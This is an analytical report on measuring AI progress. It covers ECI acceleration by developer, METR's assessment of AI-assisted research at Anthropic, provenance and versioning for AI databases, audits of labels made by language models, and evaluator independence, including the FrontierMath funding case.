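A line fitted to the seven remaining models rises by only 4.4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Small models had to be unusually good to stay in the sample, while all the large ones passed. Epoch's list of notable models probably has the same bias, because of its cost test. Anyone studying returns to compute should use the full file, or at least compare the slopes from the full and filtered data.

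Charts of record scores have a different selection problem because they keep only models that beat every earlier one. Scores contain some luck, so companies that release models more often will set more records even if the underlying pace of progress has not changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dealt with release frequency partly by drawing straight lines between the record-setting models and giving every day equal weight, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

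### A total can speed up when its parts do not

The growth rate of a total can change as its composition shifts, even if each company in it keeps growing at the same rate. In Epoch's fitted revenue trends (see the section on investment), Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, and each is at about $43 billion in August 2026. The totals below extend those trends backwards and forwards in time.

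| August | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.7 billion | $4.2 billion | |
| 2025 | $4.3 billion | $12.6 billion | $16.9 billion | × 4.1 |
| 2026 | $43 billion | $43 billion | $86 billion | × 5.1 |
| 2027 | $430 billion | $146 billion | $576 billion | × 6.7 |

The total grows faster every year, although neither company's growth rate changes. (The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast, because Anthropic's growth has already slowed.) In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noticed that Anthropic was driving an apparent acceleration in AI revenue and suggested that the company's growth might slow to the field's rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

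A similar dispute concerns whether AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score on its capability index, the ECI, using data up to December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The estimate is rough because only 17 of the 149 models in the data had set a record. Epoch's 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and its range for the date was March 2023 to August 2024.

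That entire range falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which most people credit with the speed-up. The method may explain the mismatch, because two connected lines cannot show a sudden jump, so the best fit may put the bend too early. In its April 2026 report, Epoch instead fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. This worked best for three of its four measures, showing a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models. By September 2026, Epoch estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

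In a November 2026 post on LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 speed-up happened only at OpenAI. OpenAI's models improved faster, overtook the rest and set most of the records for a while, so the industry's trend reflected OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025. On this account, each company's pace of improvement roughly doubled once, but at different times.

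Epoch's September data make it possible to check this. The rates below divide the gain between two models by the time between their releases.

| Developer | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 15.6 |
| Google | PaLM 2-L, May 2023 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | 13.2 |
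| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 17.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22.4 |

The figures support nostalgebraist's main claim that only OpenAI sped up dramatically in 2024. The first two rows leave out a jump of 7.6 points between GPT-4o and o1-mini. Counting it in the earlier period raises that period's rate to 7.0 and makes the speed-up about twofold, as nostalgebraist describes. The late change at Anthropic is less certain because it depends heavily on one model, Fable 5. If the last row stopped at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the rate would be 16.4.

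In 2023 Google and Anthropic were well behind GPT-4. Catching up is usually easier than leading, so their early rates may be high because they were learning to do what OpenAI had already done. If so, keeping up a similar pace after reaching the frontier was itself a kind of acceleration, which supports Epoch's finding but doesn't show in the table. The finding is also correct as a statement about the best model available at any time, which is what matters to people planning for new risks. It misleads only if readers take it to mean that every developer sped up in 2024.

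### Why the cause matters

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's internal version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With all developers included, the ratio was only 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research explained about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

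Nostalgebraist suspects a simpler cause. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning for its reasoning models about a year after OpenAI did, and got the same boost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's estimate and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. But a late boost from reinforcement learning would give no reason to expect it that soon.

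| Evidence | If Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning late | If AI is speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores after 2025 | Rise in a straight line at the new rate | Rise ever more steeply |
| OpenAI's scores in 2026 | No second speed-up | A second speed-up, if it uses AI as much |
| Anthropic's compute for reinforcement learning | Grew sharply before the change | Need not have grown sharply |

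Public data already provide limited evidence about OpenAI. Its best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and by about 17 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so its progress had hardly sped up again by April 2026. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own report on its research. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. However, most of that growth in use came after GPT-5.5 Pro's release, and its effects might take months to show up in new models.

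The third row would be the most informative, but outsiders do not know how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning in each model. They also cannot check most of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even among the published points, analysts can choose which to include. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with public models only, with Anthropic's largest models only, and without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. A jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fitted the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump combined with a steeper slope would leave less to be explained by AI research assistance.

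A single company's trend can also change for reasons specific to that company. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026 (see the section on benchmarks). *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes this to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixing the problem and applying two years of delayed research at once. gw does not claim to be certain but considers this the leading explanation. If it is right, the steep decline will not last, and it would be a mistake to project it forward or apply it to other developers.

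### Checks before publishing a link

An analyst who finds a correlation between two AI series can run most of these checks in a day.

1. Find out how each value was made, and remove any that a compiler calculated from the other series or from an input they share.
2. Repeat the analysis with changes instead of levels, and report how many changes there are.
3. Replace one series with something unrelated that rose over the same years, such as sales of electric cars. If the correlation is just as strong, the original one was worth very little.
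4. Compare the full dataset with the notable or record-setting models.
5. Fit each developer separately.
6. Drop each data point in turn. A result that depends on one model should say so.
7. Fit the relationship to the earlier data and see how well it predicts the later data.

The April 2026 report is a good model for the last two. Epoch fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and judged them mainly by their errors in predicting the following six months. It chose the six-month period in advance, so it could not pick a period that favoured its preferred curve. It then removed data points to see whether the ranking changed. For each measure, several accelerating curves did about equally well, so Epoch concluded that progress had sped up but did not settle on a precise growth rate.

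A correlation that passes all seven checks can still come from a common cause. More money for AI pays for larger training runs and more products, and more products expose more people to harm. To separate the effect of compute from the effect of use, an analyst needs a case where one changed and the other did not.

### When a correlation is good enough

Forecasters can use a correlation without knowing its cause, as long as whatever produced it continues. Epoch's September trend is a fair test because it was fitted to models released by June 2026. The trend line predicts a record ECI score of 168 by 12 November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month. The forecast was useful, but the result was at the top of the interval, and Epoch's change of method in November moved scores by about a point. Another result that far above the line would be a good reason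 to doubt that the trend is straight.

Forecasts are less reliable when they apply a correlation to conditions different from those in which it was measured. ECI scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well, but may not predict performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from the ECI with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in how the companies define a task may explain some of that gap. Even so, a manager who used the ECI to decide how long to leave a model working alone could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

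Correlations are least useful for predicting what a new policy will do, because the policy may change whatever made the two series move together. In the invented data, a forecaster who knew the size of next year's largest training run could probably estimate the number of incidents fairly well. But a government that capped training runs at this year's size might see no fall in incidents, because people would keep using existing models.

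## What must each record carry so that others can check it?

Before trusting a correlation, an analyst needs to know how the compilers arrived at each value, which is possible only if they wrote it down. Provenance is the record of where a figure came from, who changed it and how.

A few lines of notes can be enough for outsiders to check a figure. Meta released the language model Llama 2-70B in July 2023. Meta's paper reports "a cumulative 3.3M GPU hours of computation" for the Llama 2 family, and Epoch AI attributes 1,720,320 of those hours to the 70-billion-parameter model. In its notes, Epoch AI then estimates the model's training compute in two ways.

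| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and time | 1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 311.84 trillion FLOP/s × 40% utilisation | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Counting operations | 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

Epoch's field guide prints the recorded compute value as "8.1e+0", or about eight operations, so most of the exponent is missing. Multiplying the entry's utilisation, 0.4191975017, by the chip-hours and the chip's rated 312 trillion FLOP/s gives almost exactly 8.1 × 10^23. A match this close suggests that somebody calculated the utilisation from the compute figure. If so, users can't use the utilisation as an independent check on that figure.

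The recorded value is close to the average of the two results, although Epoch prefers to count operations when it can. The notes do not explain the choice. The difference is only 4%, which does not matter here but could matter for a model near a legal threshold.

### What the standards add

Several general standards could help AI databases keep better records. PROV comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Under the FAIR principles, from a 2016 paper by Mark Wilkinson and colleagues, research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions that a dataset's creators should answer in writing. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a file format for describing datasets. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote the Data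 Provenance Standards.

| Standard | Made for | What it would add | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | Anything with a history | Links from a number to its sources, calculation and author | Terms for intervals and imputed values |
| FAIR | Research data | Permanent identifiers, and metadata that outlive the data | Any test of accuracy |
| Datasheets | Machine-learning datasets | An account of purpose, gaps and upkeep | Detail on single values |
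| Croissant | Machine-learning datasets | Machine-readable columns, versions and sources | A practical version rule for tables whose old rows keep changing |
| Data Provenance Standards | Company data, including training data | Legal rights and limits on use | A way to describe estimates |

PROV is the most useful for single figures. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) builds it from three terms. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a paper or a number. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. In the Llama 2 example, Meta's paper is an entity, the calculation is an activity that used it, and the compute estimate is a new entity. The analyst is an agent who acts on behalf of Epoch, another agent.

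PROV also distinguishes using a source from deriving something from it. Moreau and Missier illustrate the difference with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. An analyst making an estimate may likewise read a press report about a developer's chips and reject it. The record should list that report as consulted, but not as a source of the estimate.

Each field has to add its own terms to PROV. Astronomers did this in a draft standard from IVOA (2019), the alliance that connects the world's astronomical archives. Maintainers of AI data would need at least a term for whether a value was reported, estimated or imputed, and one for its interval.

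FAIR and datasheets apply to the dataset as a whole. A wrong compute figure with a permanent identifier and a clear licence could satisfy every FAIR principle. The most useful datasheet questions for a trend database are about maintenance, including whether an erratum exists and whether old versions remain available.

Croissant can attach metadata to individual values. In one example from MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), each image label includes details about the person who wrote it. A database could attach a method and an author to each compute estimate in the same way. Many tools can already read the format, since 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions, according to MLCommons (2026).

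Croissant's version rules fit AI data less well. Adding data to a live dataset doesn't require a new version number, but changing past data does. The specification's example is share prices, where last year's figures rarely change. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff add entries almost daily and often fill in compute later, so nearly every daily file would need a new version number.

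The Data Provenance Standards cover eight areas: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions (Bobbit, *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*). Legal rights deserve a field in AI databases too, because a single table can mix free data with purchased records and copyrighted news. The standards may still change, since a committee at the standards body OASIS issued a successor draft in May 2026 and took comments until 12 June (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

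### A full record

The record below combines these ideas. The facts about Llama 2 come from Meta and Epoch, but the staff, dates, versions and correction are invented.

Meta used an estimated 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train Llama 2-70B, with a 90% interval from 2.8 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24. J. Martin calculated this on 4 March 2026 by counting operations from the parameters and tokens reported in Meta's paper, and saved a copy of the paper the same day. A second calculation from chip-hours gave 7.7 × 10^23. K. Olsen repeated both calculations on 6 March and approved the record. This is version 2 of the record. Version 1 gave 8.1 × 10^23, the rounded average of the two calculations. Martin replaced it because counting operations takes priority under the database's rules when the inputs are known.

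The same record as a structured entry:

```
record:        llama-2-70b / training-compute
value:         8.4e23 FLOP
interval_90:   2.8e23 to 2.5e24 FLOP
status:        estimated
method:        operation counting
calculation:   6 x 70e9 parameters x 2e12 tokens x 1 epoch
cross_check:   7.7e23 FLOP (1,720,320 chip-hours, 40% utilisation)
quotation:     "a cumulative 3.3M GPU hours of computation"
source:        Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models
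source_link:   (address of the paper)
archived_copy: (address of the saved copy)
accessed:      2026-03-04
entered_by:    J. Martin, 2026-03-04
reviewed_by:   K. Olsen, 2026-03-06
version:       2
history:
  v1, 2026-01-12: 8.1e23 FLOP, average of two methods
  v2, 2026-03-06: 8.4e23 FLOP, method rule applied
```

The status field lets a user remove every imputed value with one filter. The archived copy matters because sources disappear. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. Staff who handle contested figures may not want their names online, so the record could show a staff number instead, as long as the organisation knows whose it is.

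Full records take time, but a database does not need them for every model at once. Epoch's field guide counts 3,731 models, including 138 frontier models. At an hour each, one person could write full records for the frontier models in about three and a half working weeks.

Incident records need the same fields, because allegations change as courts and regulators investigate them. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields for each incident, including its severity, its cause and eight kinds of harm. These would describe the event much better than most databases do now. But the schema has no field for a reviewer, a record version or a correction, so a reader could not tell whether the severity rating had changed.

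### What the databases publish now

Epoch AI already keeps much of this information. Its field guide reports notes like those quoted above for 1,690 models, or 45%, and compute values for 1,429. In March 2026, DataHub, which republishes open datasets, listed the columns in Epoch's files. The full file had columns for archived links, the date of the last change, and lower and upper bounds on compute. The frontier file also had a column for the person who created each record. None of the files had a column for a reviewer.

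The listing for the notable-models file had no column for the estimation method, so anyone who downloaded only that file could not follow Epoch's advice to filter out compute values inferred from benchmark scores.

The record of changes is the weakest part. Epoch AI's changelog had three entries by May 2026, mostly about documentation and presentation. One records a new formula for training power draw, but none gives the old and new values of any figure. The changelog also omits some changes that affect values. For example, an older Epoch AI guide converted dollar amounts to 2020 dollars, but training costs are now in 2023 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 18% between those years, so the same cost would look about 18% higher.

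Epoch AI says in its changelog that it "clarified" the test for frontier models in May 2025, but it does not give the test there, and its pages are inconsistent about whether the test covers the top five or the top ten models. Epoch has a better system for its capability index. It says that software generates the published list of benchmarks from the same settings that run the calculation. This keeps the list consistent with the method, and definitions of subsets could be generated the same way.

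Our World in Data publishes good metadata for each indicator. The metadata file for *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), its chart of AI Incident Database totals, gives a dated version, a full citation, the licence and how much the data was processed. It includes warnings that the database probably undercounts incidents and that past totals may change. It also gives the dates when Stanford HAI published its report and when Our World in Data accessed it. But it omits the date when Stanford HAI took the counts from the database, which determines how many late entries each year's total includes.

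The OECD's monitor, AIM, labels machine-written text "AI generated" and gives a reason for each classification, so readers can dispute individual classifications. But outsiders have trouble checking the whole collection because AIM, unlike the AI Incident Database, reportedly had no bulk download in 2026.

### Frozen vintages

Epoch AI updates its main file daily at a fixed URL, and its suggested citation includes an access date but no version number. The date identifies which version a researcher used, but others can't retrieve that version unless somebody kept a copy. Economists had the same problem with GDP figures until archives began keeping the old ones.

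Without such an archive, readers can't tell why two studies of AIM, the OECD's monitor, cover such different numbers of entries. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (March 2026) analysed 7,027. In April 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530, of which 9,218 were incidents and the rest hazards. By early December AIM's live page showed about 19,565. The gap between the two studies could come from different download dates, from leaving out hazards or from how the researchers collected the entries. If both had cited a numbered release, readers could open it and find out.

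A maintainer should publish a frozen release every month or quarter, alongside the daily file. Each release needs the complete table, the documentation as it stood that day, a checksum (a digital fingerprint of the file) and a permanent identifier. Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, issues a separate identifier for each version of a dataset. The releases would take up little storage. DataHub's copy of Epoch's full file is 5.72 megabytes, so even saving a copy every day for a year would need only about two gigabytes.

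A release should also state how many records it contains. DataHub lists about 21,600 rows for a file that held roughly 3,200 models in early 2026. It probably counted lines of text, and many abstracts and notes span several lines. A published record count would let anyone who copies the data catch such mistakes.

### Correction notices

A correction notice should explain why the number changed, because the consequences for people who used the old number depend on the reason. If a compiler mistyped an exponent, the old figure was always wrong, and anyone who relied on it needs to redo their work. If Epoch lowered its estimates for Anthropic's models because of new evidence, such as Kaplan's statement of December 2026, the old estimates might still have been reasonable when Epoch made them. If the maintainer changed a definition, the old figure remains correct under the old definition.

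A correction notice should give the record's identifier, the old and new values, the date, the person who approved the change and the releases that contain the old value. Maintainers should attach the notice to those releases but leave the data in them unchanged, so that researchers can still reproduce work based on them. The notice should also give the effect on the main published figures, because most users care more about totals and trends than single records.

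A monthly list is enough for most changes, since few people would read a separate notice for every small fix. A change deserves its own notice if the new value falls outside the old interval, crosses a legal threshold or visibly alters a headline figure.

Correction notices also have to reach those who republish the data. Our World in Data's file lists an update period of 365 days for the incident series. If the AIID corrected a past total in May 2026, the chart might show the old number until the following spring, unless somebody told Our World in Data. A machine-readable list of corrections would let republishers check for changes automatically.

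### Fields filled in by language models

Compilers increasingly use language models to fill in fields, because reading thousands of papers or articles by hand is slow. For *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI used one to identify the number format that developers used in training. A program searched each model's technical report and code for relevant keywords and kept 3,000 characters on either side of each match. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracted findings from these passages, then weighed them in a second step and chose a label. This process found a format for 272 of 837 notable models.

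To test the labels, Epoch AI's staff worked out the format by hand for 194 rows and found eight errors. The documentation reports this as a 4% error rate on 192 models. With a sample of that size, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 2% to 8%.

The error rate may also be higher among the labels that people use, which are the ones that name a format. Suppose the test rows resembled the notable models, so that GPT-4.1 named a format for about a third of them, or 63 rows. If all eight errors were among those 63, about 13% of the named formats would be wrong. Epoch does not break down the errors this way, but its description suggests they were concentrated there. The model sometimes named a format on weak evidence, and most errors came from cases where it had to infer the format from clues such as the hardware. Since the program already separates direct evidence from inference, Epoch could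 publish that distinction as a column so that users can drop the inferred labels.

Classification errors do more damage when the category is rare. AIM's software sorts about 1,000 news events a day, and AIM's total grows by about 25 entries a day. If the software wrongly accepted just 1% of the irrelevant events, about ten of those 25 entries would be false. An audit of only the accepted entries would find these mistakes but miss every real incident the software had rejected. Auditors therefore need to sample both accepted and rejected events.

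A sound audit starts by randomly sampling records within each label, year and language, and taking extra records from rare labels. Two people should code each record without seeing the model's answer, because seeing it would make them more likely to agree with it. Estimating an error rate near 4% to within two percentage points takes about 370 records. The auditors should also report how often they disagreed with each other. If two careful people disagree on about 10% of records, a better model will not fix the problem, because the category itself is unclear.

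Each machine-coded value should carry the exact model version, the version of the instructions, the date, the passage that supports the answer and whether a person checked it. AIM's "AI generated" mark helps, but it does not identify the model. General warnings about errors are less useful than these details. For example, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of whether companies disclose the risks behind AI incidents, lists possible misreadings by its language-model coders among its limitations. Readers need an error rate for each label to judge how much misreadings could change a result.

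### When the classifying model changes

Replacing the language model can change a series even if nothing in the world has changed. Suppose the news contains 10,000 events a year, 1,000 of them real AI incidents, and the maintainer switches models.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real incidents accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Share of other events wrongly accepted | 1% | 2% |
| Real incidents recorded | 700 | 900 |
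| False entries | 90 | 180 |
| Recorded total | 790 | 1,080 |

The recorded total rises by 37%. If the maintainer knows both error rates, a formula from medical testing can remove the effect:

true share = (recorded share − share wrongly accepted) / (share of real incidents accepted − share wrongly accepted)

This gives (7.9% − 1%) / (70% − 1%) = 10% for the old model and (10.8% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 10% for the new one. The formula is sensitive to errors in the audit. If the auditors thought the old model wrongly accepted 2% of other events instead of 1%, the old model's estimate would fall to 8.7%.

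Multiplying the old figures by 1.37 is simpler but less reliable. In a year with 2,000 real incidents among the 10,000 events, the old model would record 1,480 and the new one 1,960, a ratio of 1.32. The best solution is to run the new model over the whole archive, which requires the maintainer to have kept the rejected events. If that isn't possible, the maintainer should run both models on the same few months of news, publish both totals and mark a break in the series.

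Companies retire their models and sometimes update them under the same name, so a maintainer may be unable to run an old model again. If the maintainer has saved all of its answers, including the rejections, they can still be compared with its successor's. With an open-weight model, the maintainer can keep a copy and rerun it years later. Either way, the maintainer should test each new model on a fixed set of events that people have already coded, and keep part of that set private so that the answers do not end up in the model's training data.

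## Who should run these databases, and who checks them?

Full records let outsiders repeat a maintainer's calculations, but many of the inputs still come from the companies that the databases describe. Some of these companies also pay for benchmarks, choose their own inspectors, and can remove evidence from the inspectors' reports before publication.

### What the Transparency Index scores

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers check each AI developer against 100 indicators and give a point for every satisfactory disclosure. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources behind a model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model and its testing, and 36 concern its distribution, use and effects. One indicator is whether the company disclosed the compute used in the final training run. A company could get that point with a wrong figure, because the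 indicator covers only disclosure.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the index's method changed in both of the last two editions, so the recent fall in the average score is hard to interpret.

| Edition | Average | Indicators | Companies | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | Original 100 | 10 | Researchers' own search |
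| 2024 | 58 | Original 100 | 14 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 40 | Revised 100 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own search for six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies for reports, in which they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public gained that information, but the rise does not show that companies had become more open without being asked.

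The fall in 2025 also has several causes. The researchers added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below average. Judging by the published scores and group averages, the average would be about 45 without them, so they account for roughly five points of the 17-point fall. The researchers also revised the indicators to cover more about how companies acquire training data, and most companies disclose little about this. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a refusal to take part.

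Still, some of the decline is real. Six companies scored lower in the later edition, with drops ranging from two points (Amazon) to 37 points (Mistral), and a few stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025. Cases like this are better evidence than the average because the company and the question are the same in both years.

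### What companies publish about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three measures and gives the company's own figures for them. The measures cover how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company also explained its methods so that other developers could use them.

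These figures fill a gap. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". But forecasters already rely on figures that nobody outside the companies can reproduce. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. If Anthropic's staff define "leading" generously, the forecast date is too early, and readers have no second source to check it against.

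Compute should be the easiest of the three to check. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, since chips and power leave physical traces. But a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information the company could not share publicly. In December, the company said only that most of its 2026 models had stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a data centre holds, but they can't see how a company divides them between research and customers.

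Oversight is much harder to verify, even with access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. An auditor can count the agent actions a person reviewed, but there is no agreed test for the quality of those reviews.

### What METR could see and readers could not

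Anthropic lets independent evaluators see information it will not publish. The best test of this arrangement so far is METR's assessment of AI research at the company, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

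Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It told METR that its redactions, which covered most of the key evidence, were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

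| METR's finding | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models improved faster | Public benchmark scores, which they can analyse themselves |
| Its unreleased models continued the faster trend | METR's chart, but no access to the models |
| Growth in training compute does not explain the change | METR's judgement, without the company's compute totals |
| No bottleneck was holding back progress | METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |
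| Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration | METR's comparison with a private version |

The first two rows are the weaker part of METR's case. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's index scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Evidence in the lower rows made METR more confident than those numbers alone would justify, so readers have to decide how far they trust METR.

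Readers have some good reasons to trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR listed many ways it could be wrong and disclosed disagreement among its own staff. METR has also criticised Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions.

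But Anthropic invited METR, and its chief executive had singled out METR as a suitable evaluator. A company can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but those rules do not cover an evaluator's dependence on the company for access. A second team answering the same question from the same internal data would be a much better safeguard. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but it has not announced a repeat of METR's study.

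The terms of publication also matter. A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed another part of the August risk report under an older agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it did not and redacted nothing. When a company holds a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed, so even a long run of favourable ones proves little. If the company can only redact, and the reviewer may disclose that it did, the public at least learns that the review took place.

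### Who paid for FrontierMath

A database or benchmark can also depend on a company for money. Epoch AI announced its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Journalists explained that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. But readers did not know that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions.

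The funding became public only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score, which was more than ten times the previous best of 2%. Epoch AI updated its paper that day to name OpenAI, but did not say who owned the problems or had access to them. In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not been told about the funding, as Fortune (2025) reported. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, according to The Decoder.

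Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funder or its access to the data, and that Epoch should have "negotiated harder". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a slightly different account, confirming that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly but saying that Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch was free to mention a sponsor but not to identify it. In that case, the contract explains why the public did not know about OpenAI's funding, but only partly explains why the contributing mathematicians did not.

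Besiroglu also said that Epoch had a separate set of problems, which OpenAI had not seen, to verify results. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce, pointed out that this set did not exist yet. Epoch clarified that it was still finalising the set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders couldn't rule it out, and that did the damage. A set of 50 problems only partly fixes this. A score of 25% on the set has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the set would reveal a large unfair advantage but could easily miss a small one.

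Epoch promised to disclose sponsorship and data access in future, publicly and to contributors before they start work. It could still test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, as it later did with o3. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, including rival developers and other evaluators, even though OpenAI could study them freely.

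### When a figure has consequences

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. An AI indicator may track ability or risk well while only researchers read it, but when a law or a funding decision depends on it, companies have a reason to change the number without changing what it was supposed to measure.

Whether companies want a reported figure to be high or low depends on how it is used. They want high benchmark scores because these attract customers and investors, which helps explain why Meta submitted 27 private variants to Arena before releasing Llama 4. They want a low figure if exceeding a threshold brings new duties. For example, a developer near a legal compute threshold could move some of the work into a teacher model or other steps that the rule doesn't count.

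Anthropic's August risk report shows how much wording can matter when an estimate is close to a threshold. The company's safety policy sets a warning threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. The public report described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

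This does not prove gaming, since each statement was defensible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones.

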